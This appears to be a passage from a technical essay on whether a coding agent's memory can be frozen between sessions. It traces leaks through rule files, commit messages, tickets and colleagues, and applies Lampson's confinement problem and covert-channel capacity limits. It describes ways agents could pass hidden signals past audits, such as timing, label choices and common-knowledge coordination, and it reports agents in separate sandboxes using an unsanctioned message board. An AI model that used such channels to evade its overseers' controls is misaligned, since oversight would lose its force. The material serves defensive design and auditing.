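| No memory | SWE-agent, OpenHands, AutoCodeRover, mini-swe-agent, DARS-Agent | nobody |
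| Results of earlier stages, so that an interrupted run can resume | Agentless | the harness |
| A settings file and an index of the code | Aider | the user writes the settings, the harness the index |
| Rules or memories that later sessions load | Cline, Gemini CLI | the agent's model |
| Complete session histories | OpenCode | the harness |
| Memories extracted from past sessions | Codex CLI | other models, in the background |
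| A memory service, a map of the code and saved checkpoints | Prometheus | the harness |

Cline and Gemini CLI matter most for a freeze because their models write instructions into the project. Cline's `new_rule` tool creates files in the `.clinerules/` folder, and Gemini CLI's `save_memory` tool adds text to `GEMINI.md`. Rombaut found that both harnesses load these files into the system prompts of future sessions. The memory store is therefore part of the repository, and protecting a separate memory folder while leaving the repository writable doesn't freeze it. Removing the two tools wouldn't be enough either, because both agents can edit files without them.

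Cline also reads rule files meant for other products, including `AGENTS.md`, so a lesson one agent writes for itself can become an instruction to a different agent.

The five agents in the first row still need a freeze, because "no memory" describes only what the harness was built to do. OpenHands, for example, loads `.openhands_instructions` and `.cursorrules` from the project folder. Rombaut doesn't count these files as memory because people write them and the agent never updates them. But OpenHands also gives its model tools for editing files and running commands. Unless something prevents it, the model could add `--serial` to `.cursorrules` in session 4 and receive it in the prompt for session 5. Even mini-swe-agent, whose only tool is a shell, can write a note to a file and read it back later.

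The category is also unclear at the other end. Rombaut counts Aider among the agents with persistent memory, although users write its settings file too.

Some harnesses keep records that could serve as memory, although they exist for other purposes. After each tool call, Cline saves the state of the files to a hidden Git repository, separate from the project's own, so that users can undo changes. Claude Code and Codex save a full log of every session on the user's machine. Alderson describes having an agent search these logs for ways to improve `CLAUDE.md`. If a frozen agent can open the log of session 4, it can read about the failed tests and the flag that fixed them, even though nobody wrote a note.

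Rombaut's survey covers versions from early 2026, and several of these projects change quickly. Claude Code isn't among the 13 because Anthropic had not published its source code. Rombaut read the code without running the agents, so the survey shows what each harness supports, but not how often agents leave themselves notes in ordinary files.

### Files the harness loads and files the agent must open

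A note can affect a later session only if its text reaches the context. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Memorix*, describe several ways this happens in current harnesses:

- The harness loads the project's main rule file, such as `AGENTS.md`, in full before the agent starts. If that file refers to other files, the harness may load those too.
- The harness loads a rule file in a subfolder once the agent opens something in that subfolder.
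- For a skill, the harness loads only the name and description, and the agent decides whether to open the rest.
- For any other file, the harness loads nothing, and the agent sees the text only if it opens the file.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving agents nine small tasks, each with a rule to follow. They delivered the same rules in different ways and ran each combination four times. In one comparison they changed only the name of the rule file. Claude Code automatically loaded `CLAUDE.md` but ignored `AGENTS.md`.

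On two of the nine tasks, a model had followed the rule without seeing it, so those tasks are weak evidence of whether the rule reached the model. On the other seven, Claude Code obeyed the rule in 24 of 28 runs when it was in `CLAUDE.md` and in 6 of 28 when the same text was in `AGENTS.md`. All four failures with `CLAUDE.md` came from one task about which of several rules had priority, and no other harness solved that task either. In the six successes with `AGENTS.md`, the agent may have found the file itself or happened to follow the rule without reading it.

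The test is small and used rules written by people, not lessons from an agent, but the difference is large enough to suggest that an audit should begin with the files the harness loads. A line about `--serial` in one of those files will reach every later session, while in another file it will reach only the sessions that open it, although an agent that has to run tests has a good reason to look in the README.

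Hashing the automatically loaded files isn't enough, because they can include other files. Suppose `GEMINI.md` contains the reference `@docs/testing.md`. If the agent adds the flag to `docs/testing.md` in session 4, the hash of `GEMINI.md` stays the same, but session 5 starts with the flag in its context. The team should therefore hash the full text that the harness sends to the model, with all such references filled in.

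Files that an agent reads from the project can also make a large difference to its work. Zhang and colleagues' system, Memorix, selects useful material in advance, such as records of earlier work, and places it in the project as ordinary files. On a benchmark of related coding tasks, agents solved 64.6% with these files and 44.4% with no memory. The researchers were testing their own system, and because it selects material carefully, notes that an agent happens to leave while working would probably help less.

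### Commit messages, comments, tickets and people

The most ordinary places for an agent to leave a lesson are where programmers explain their work to each other, such as code comments. In session 4, the agent might write above the tests, "These share a database, so run them with `--serial`." This is good practice, and a human reviewer would probably approve it. If the agent opens the file in a later session, it will read the comment.

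The agent might instead put the same sentence in its commit message. Git stores that message with the project's history, outside the files that programmers edit, so comparing those files doesn't reveal it. An agent that runs `git log` sees it, and Anthropic's method for long tasks relies on agents reading that log. Willison points out that the history is "just files on disk" and that Git includes tools for rewriting it, so an auditor who reads the log a month later may not find the message that session 5 read.

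Tickets are even harder to audit, because their text is stored on a server and copying the sandbox doesn't capture it. Shared documents have the same problem, and people also rewrite them. A colleague might move the agent's comment into the team's testing guide and reword it so that a search for `--serial` no longer finds it.

Agents can also pass on lessons in messages to people in a team's chat or directly to other agents. Separate sandboxes don't prevent this if the agents can all write to the same place. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* (noze) puts the number of messages at more than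 70,000.

State that passes through people is the hardest to trace. Suppose an agent reports at the end of session 4 that it fixed the bug and had to run the tests with `--serial`. A colleague reads the report and, a week later, assigns the agent another task, adding, "Remember to run the tests one at a time." Her instruction gives the agent a lesson from session 4 without touching the memory store or any file in the project. But she may have known about the problem for years, in which case nothing has carried over, and she may not remember where she learnt it.

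A team can't avoid this by telling the agent not to share its discoveries, because people need to know what the agent did and why, especially if they have to check its work.

### The comment on the ticket

Suppose the team keeps its memory store read-only, gives every session a new sandbox, and checks the repository for changes before each session. That check revealed the README line about `--serial`, and somebody deleted it before session 5. But in session 4, the agent had also left a comment on the bug's ticket: "Fixed. Note that the tests pass only with `--serial`."

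Sessions 5 and 6 involve other parts of the program, and the agent doesn't open the old ticket. Then a customer reports that the bug has come back. A colleague gives the agent a new ticket that links to the old one, which starts session 7. The agent reads both tickets, fixes the bug and uses `--serial` the first time it runs the tests. Without the comment from session 4, it would have had to find the flag by trial and error again.

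The team now checks the memory store and finds that its hash is still `5f37d1ac`, as on the day of the freeze. The version history shows no change since then, and the only attempted write is the one the file system rejected in session 4. The store is unchanged, as claimed, but the claims of unchanged behaviour and no carry-over are both false.

Nobody broke any of the team's written rules. The agent was supposed to comment on tickets, and its comment was accurate and useful. In session 7, it sensibly read the background to its task.

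The table shows how four common checks handle a lesson from session 4, depending on where the agent leaves it. It assumes the agent uploads its commits and Beads database, and the next session downloads them into a new sandbox. The sandbox diff compares the sandbox's own disk, including the repository folder, at the start and end of session 4. It doesn't cover the memory store, which is a separate mount.

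| Where the lesson is | Read-only store | Store hash | New sandbox | Sandbox diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `procedures.md` in the memory store | blocks the write | shows a change | no effect | shows nothing |
| Settings file in the sandbox's home directory | no effect | shows nothing | removes it | shows the text |
| Session log on the sandbox's disk | no effect | shows nothing | removes it | shows the text |
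| README, code comment or `AGENTS.md` in the repository | no effect | shows nothing | no effect | shows the text |
| Commit message | no effect | shows nothing | no effect | shows new compressed files in the `.git` folder |
| Beads database in the project folder | no effect | shows nothing | no effect | shows that database files changed |
| Ticket comment | no effect | shows nothing | no effect | shows nothing |
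| Shared document or chat message | no effect | shows nothing | no effect | shows nothing |
| A colleague who repeats it | no effect | shows nothing | no effect | shows nothing |

When an agent leaves state in a commit message or a Beads database, the sandbox diff shows only that something changed, so the auditor needs another program to read the content.

If the harness logs every tool call, an auditor can find the request that posted the ticket comment in the transcript of session 4 and the request that read it in the transcript of session 7. For the colleague who repeats what the agent told her, the transcripts contain only the flag in the agent's report and, a week later, the advice in her instructions to run the tests one at a time.

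## Can the surroundings be frozen too?

The team froze its memory store, but session 7 still learnt about `--serial` from a ticket. To rule this out, the team would have to stop anything session 4 learnt from reaching a later session. Security researchers have studied a similar problem for more than fifty years. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data without the program leaking that data to the program's owner.

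### Lampson's leaks and rules

Lampson first requires a confined program to be memoryless, meaning it can't keep information inside itself from one call to the next. He thought this was easy to enforce. In the programming language ALGOL, for example, a procedure is memoryless if none of its variables keep their values between calls and it uses no global variables, which other procedures can also read and change. A new session with an empty context and no memory store keeps nothing of its own. But the repository and the tickets work like global variables, so the agent isn't memoryless by the ALGOL definition.

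Lampson then lists seven possible leaks. Each has a counterpart in the running example.

| Leak in Lampson's list | What session 4 could do |
|---|---|
| The program collects data in its own memory until its owner calls it | Save a note in the memory store |
| It writes to a permanent file in its owner's directory | Add a line to the README |
| It creates a temporary file that the owner reads before the program finishes | Put a file in a shared folder while another session is running |
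| It sends a message to a process that the owner controls | Send a message to another agent |
| It encodes data in the bill for its services | Put the lesson in the bug fix |
| It opens and closes files, and another program detects which ones are in use | Do the same while another session is running |
| It varies its load on the computer, and another program measures the effect | Do the same while another session is running |

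The load, the temporary file and the file locks work only while both programs are running, so a team that runs one session at a time closes all three channels.

The simplest rule that prevents every leak is total isolation, which forbids the program from calling any other program. Lampson called this impractical, and it would stop a coding agent from running the tests. Another rule, transitivity, lets the program call others if each is either trusted or also confined. In the running example, that rule would apply to the test program, the ticket server and the agent that sorts tickets.

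Lampson proposed masking for channels that have to stay open, such as the bill. Masking lets the customer decide what goes into these channels. The customer calculates the bill from published specifications, and the service can only accept or refuse the job. The operating system must then make the program follow the customer's specification, for instance by slowing it down so its running time reveals nothing.

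A customer can calculate a bill, so masking works for it, but masking doesn't work for a bug fix because a team that could specify the fix in advance wouldn't need the agent.

Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in an even moderately complex system. Hook (2007), in *Confinement*, quotes a 1975 reply by Lipner, who thought that storage and legitimate channels, such as files and the bill, could be closed with little loss of efficiency. Lipner wrote that closing covert channels, such as system load, seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Closing the legitimate channels would also make an agent less useful, because it delivers its work through them.

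### When a program informs its own later sessions

Unlike Lampson's customer, who can't control what the program's owner reads, the team decides what session 5 may open. It can therefore block a lesson when session 5 tries to read it, as well as when an earlier session tries to save it.

However, Lampson's customer can keep the program's answer private, while the team puts its answer, the bug fix, in the repository where session 5 will work.

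A coding agent also usually has a different motive from the programs Lampson had to allow for, which were written to leak. It will normally write `--serial` in plain words in an obvious place because the note is useful, so the team should deal with READMEs and tickets before file locks.

An agent that did want to hide a message would have an advantage over Lampson's program. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that capable agents can use common knowledge to agree on a signal's meaning without using any of the channel's capacity to do so. Two sessions of the same model have nearly all their knowledge in common, so this should be easier for them than for most agents.

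### Rebuilding the workspace

The team has four main ways to limit what passes through the surroundings.

| Measure | What it closes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the whole workspace from a fixed image for every session | Files, settings and local databases | Outside services, and any work the team puts back | Somebody has to save and reapply the work |
| Hold writes for review before later sessions can read them | Lessons that the reviewer recognises | Lessons that the reviewer misses or repeats | Reviewers' time, and delays |
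| Restrict outputs to a fixed format | Free text | The choice among the permitted values, and its timing | The agent can't explain itself or write code |
| Keep earlier outputs out of later inputs | Whatever the team can trace to an earlier session | Lessons that people have reworded | The agent can't build on its own work |

Rebuilding from an image removes the README line about `--serial`, along with any notes in hidden folders that nobody thought to check. It also removes the bug fix, which has to stay. The team can bring the fix back in three steps:

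1. Start from the image saved on the day of the freeze.
2. Apply the code changes that somebody has approved since then, with commit messages written by that person.
3. Leave out everything else that earlier sessions produced.

The README line isn't on the approved list, so session 5 never sees it. Whatever the bug fix itself reveals still gets through.

Resetting the sandbox doesn't reset the services outside it, so the two can become inconsistent. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If somebody restores only the local files, the report no longer matches the database. In the running example, if the team rejects the bug fix and rebuilds the repository, the ticket still lists the bug as fixed, which could mislead the agent in session 5.

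### Services that nobody can roll back

Under the test in *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026), a system can guarantee to reverse an effect only if it alone can change the place where the effect occurs and can restore that place to its earlier state. A shared ticket server fails this test because colleagues write there too. Email fails because nobody can take a message back from the recipient's inbox. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) adds other examples: posts in public channels, blockchain transactions and the deletion of files from a remote store the system doesn't control.

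Payments are a borderline case. *AtomicFaaS* (2026), which describes a system for undoing the outside effects of cloud programs, counts a payment as invertible because a refund cancels it. *Atomix* (2026), which describes a similar system for agents, counts payments among the effects that nobody can undo. For a freeze, it is safer to treat payments as irreversible, because a refund restores the balance but leaves two entries on the statement, and a later session that reads the statement can learn from both.

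Even a successful reversal may come too late. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) calls it "phantom compensation" when a system reverses an effect but one of its outside consequences remains. If the team deletes the agent's ticket comment after the ticket server has emailed it to five people, the tip about `--serial` is still in their inboxes.

*Safe to Resume?* (2026) found no general mechanism that ties an agent's saved states to arbitrary changes in outside services. In its example, a service creates a credential, the agent fails before recording this, and a rollback makes the agent request a second credential while the first still exists. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, only 27 offer any way to roll back.

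### Holding writes for review

If a message can't be undone, the system can instead hold it until the work is final. *Atomix* tested this with a workflow that sent real emails and sometimes had to abort, for one of five reasons such as a tool failure or a timeout. A method that tried to compensate afterwards let unwanted messages out for four of the five reasons. Holding the messages let no unwanted ones out, and every valid message still arrived. When the experimenters deliberately misclassified the tools' effects, the system didn't hold the messages, and 60% of the aborted runs let unwanted ones out. The protection therefore depends on someone classifying every tool correctly.

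GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes a product built along these lines. The agent has only read access and submits requests, such as a request to post a comment. A separate job with write permission then checks each request against the team's settings and carries it out. Whether a person reviews a request depends on the team's configuration. A team that wants a freeze has to add that review and keep pending requests where no later session can read them.

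*AtomicFaaS* defers an effect only if the program doesn't need it to compute its result. Session 4 can finish its work before its ticket comment is published, but if it needs a reply from a service to finish, the request to that service can't be deferred.

Reviewers will also miss some lessons, as the mislabelled lines in the study by Herbold and colleagues suggest. A reviewer who rejects the comment about `--serial` now knows about the flag and may mention it when assigning the next task.

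### Restricting outputs to a fixed format

A fixed output format removes most of the reviewer's work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) ranks types of output by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries the least, a choice from a fixed list carries more, and free text can carry an unlimited amount.

The settings need care, because a format can allow more than it appears to. In GitHub's product, a team can restrict an agent to a list of approved labels, but each label may come with a written rationale unless the team's settings exclude that field. The list can also contain patterns such as `team-*`. If the team also lets the job create missing labels, the agent could presumably create one called `team-run-tests-serially`.

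A fixed format suits an agent that sorts tickets. It is no use for the bug fix, which has to be code.

### Keeping earlier outputs out of later inputs

The team can also control what later sessions read and let the agent write freely. *SPA* (2026) explains information-flow control, which labels data and allows it to flow only where the labels permit. A team could label everything that sessions produce after the freeze and block later sessions from reading it. This would have kept the ticket comment out of session 7 while leaving it on the server for people to read.

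GitHub already supplies some of the tools for this. GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance includes settings that limit which repositories an agent reads and set a minimum integrity level for their content. GitHub also adds a hidden marker to the issues, comments and pull requests that an agent's workflow creates, so a harness could search for the marker and leave those items out. But custom jobs that call GitHub directly don't add the marker automatically, and the marker doesn't carry over when a colleague rewords a tip in the team's testing guide.

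GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a weaker separation, in which an issue created by an agent doesn't trigger other workflows. This prevents endless loops, but a session that starts for another reason can still read the issue.

Labels also tend to spread. In one system that *SPA* describes, the label on the agent's context combines the labels of everything the agent has read. Once session 5 reads a labelled file, everything it writes is labelled too. In a busy repository, much of the code could soon be off limits. If the agent can't see its own bug fix, it may fix the same bug again or write code that conflicts with the fix.

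### The argument from useful output

All four measures either let something through or make the agent less useful. A short argument suggests that no better measure would avoid this:

1. A useful agent changes something.
2. If later sessions can observe the change, it can carry information to them.
3. Therefore, only an agent whose results never reach its later sessions meets the claim that nothing carries over.

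A useful agent almost certainly changes something, since even one that only answers questions changes what somebody knows. But the change need not affect later sessions. In a benchmark, an evaluator can collect the answers and show none of them to later sessions. An agent can also work for a different customer each time, provided the customers share nothing. Both agents are useful and can still meet the claim, and the argument allows for them because their results never reach their later sessions.

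The statement about information has an exception. A change carries information only if it could have turned out differently. Let $S$ be what happened in session 4 and $X$ the result that session 5 sees. Then

$$I(S; X) \le H(X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, as before, and $H(X)$ is the entropy of the result, the average number of bits needed to say which result occurred. If the team can predict the result with certainty from what it knew at the freeze, $H(X)$ is zero and nothing carries over. A job that sorts a list alphabetically is an example, because anyone with the old list can work out the new one. This is also why Lampson's masking works.

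The conclusion therefore needs correcting, because an agent whose results are fully predictable also meets the claim. This case doesn't help with a coding agent, because its team uses it to find fixes that nobody has worked out yet.

A team can't guarantee the claim while it leaves unpredictable results where later sessions can read them. The claim may still turn out to be true, because session 5 may never open the file that session 4 changed.

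The bug fix in `orders.py` is such a result. It may never mention the tests, but there are usually several correct ways to write it, with different names or a different order of steps. If 1,000 versions are equally acceptable, the agent's choice among them can carry about 10 bits. The team can reduce this by running an automatic formatter or having a person rewrite the fix. The information in the fix itself remains either way, and that information is the reason for keeping the fix.

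### A limit in bits

If the team can't stop all information from leaving the agent, it can still limit how much does. Lampson suggested bounding the capacity of covert channels as an easier alternative to closing them, and the same approach works for legitimate outputs.

Suppose the team also freezes the agent that sorts tickets. Each session receives one ticket and has to give it exactly one of eight labels. A choice among $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so one label carries at most 3. Over $N$ sessions, the labels carry at most

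$$N \log_2 k = 1{,}000 \times \log_2 8 = 3{,}000 \text{ bits} = 375 \text{ bytes}$$

This limit holds however the agent encodes a message, because 1,000 sessions can produce only $8^{1000}$ different sequences of labels. It doesn't require anyone to detect the message or guess the agent's intentions.

The calculation depends on the exact rules. If a session may leave a ticket unlabelled, it has nine options and can carry 3.17 bits. If it may apply any combination of the eight labels, it can carry 8 bits. If it may also choose which of 100 tickets to label, that adds 6.6 bits. By default, GitHub's product allows five labelling requests per run with up to ten labels each, so the team would have to lower both limits to one. The team would also need a default label for tickets the agent leaves alone.

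Free text carries far more information than labels. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) uses about 17 bits per token as an upper bound, so a single comment of about 180 tokens could hold as much as all 1,000 labels. Ordinary prose uses much less of this capacity because most words are partly predictable. Language models can compress it to about a tenth of its size, or roughly 0.8 bits per character. At that rate, 3,000 bits would take 3,750 characters, or about 600 words. A GitHub issue can have up to 65,000 characters.

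The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) already uses this kind of limit. It calls for hardware that caps how fast data can leave the area where an AI company keeps its model weights. The cap holds even if a theft goes undetected, and it works well because weights are so large that copying them would take impractically long. But a lesson such as `--serial` is only eight characters long, so a cap designed for weights would hardly delay it.

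### Small messages can matter

A limit in bits restricts how much information gets through, but not how important it is. If the only plausible options are no flag, `--serial` and `--no-cache`, then naming the right one takes 1.6 bits. One label is enough if it means the same thing in both sessions. Schroeder de Witt makes the general point that limiting leaked information does not necessarily limit the harm, because an agent can use its few bits for whatever matters most.

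Rinberg and colleagues tried to measure how much a few bits of information can improve a model's answers. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempted problems in mathematics, science and coding. It then asked a larger model, Claude Opus, ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt and revised its answer. Of the problems that Haiku had failed and Opus could solve, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% on the easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the harder ones.

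Most of this improvement probably didn't come from the ten bits. In a control experiment, Haiku answered its own questions and often did nearly as well. On one set of school mathematics problems, it solved 19.1% of the problems it had failed with its own answers and 23.3% with answers from Opus. On a set of competition problems, it did better without Opus. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that ten bits can transfer a lot of ability. A test flag needs to transfer much less, because the later session can already act on it.

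Rates can mislead for a similar reason. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a channel whose first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second two, the third four, and so on. After $n$ bits, the average rate is

$$\frac{n}{2^n - 1}$$

which approaches zero as $n$ grows. By the standard definition, the channel has no capacity at all. Yet it delivers a four-bit message perfectly in 15 units of time. Moskowitz and Kang therefore recommend that designers also specify how long a message they will tolerate, how quickly it may arrive and how accurately. For the ticket-sorting agent, the team should state the limit of 3 bits per session as well as the total of 3,000, because a useful lesson could arrive with the very first label.

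### Timing needs its own limit

The 3,000 bits cover only the choice of label. If the ticket server records when each label appears, and a session can choose any second within an hour, the timing can carry up to 11.8 bits, almost four times as much as the label. A session can also pass information through other side effects, such as the number of failed requests, the storage it uses, or the bill, which is on Lampson's list.

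The team can remove the timing channel for labels by having a separate job publish them all at midnight, in the order the tickets arrived. The labels then reveal nothing about when each session made its choice, but people have to wait up to a day for them.

Another option is to add noise, but this can also hurt performance. In an example from Moskowitz and Kang, a database update needs all 15 users to accept it, and one of them can send a secret signal by refusing. Random refusals by the others would help hide that signal. But if every user randomly refuses 10% of the time, an update with no secret signal takes about five attempts on average, and at 30% it takes about 211.

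Moskowitz and Kang concluded that designers can never completely eliminate covert channels from many practical systems. A team can add up its limits for labels, timing and every other channel it has identified, but the total doesn't include channels it has missed.
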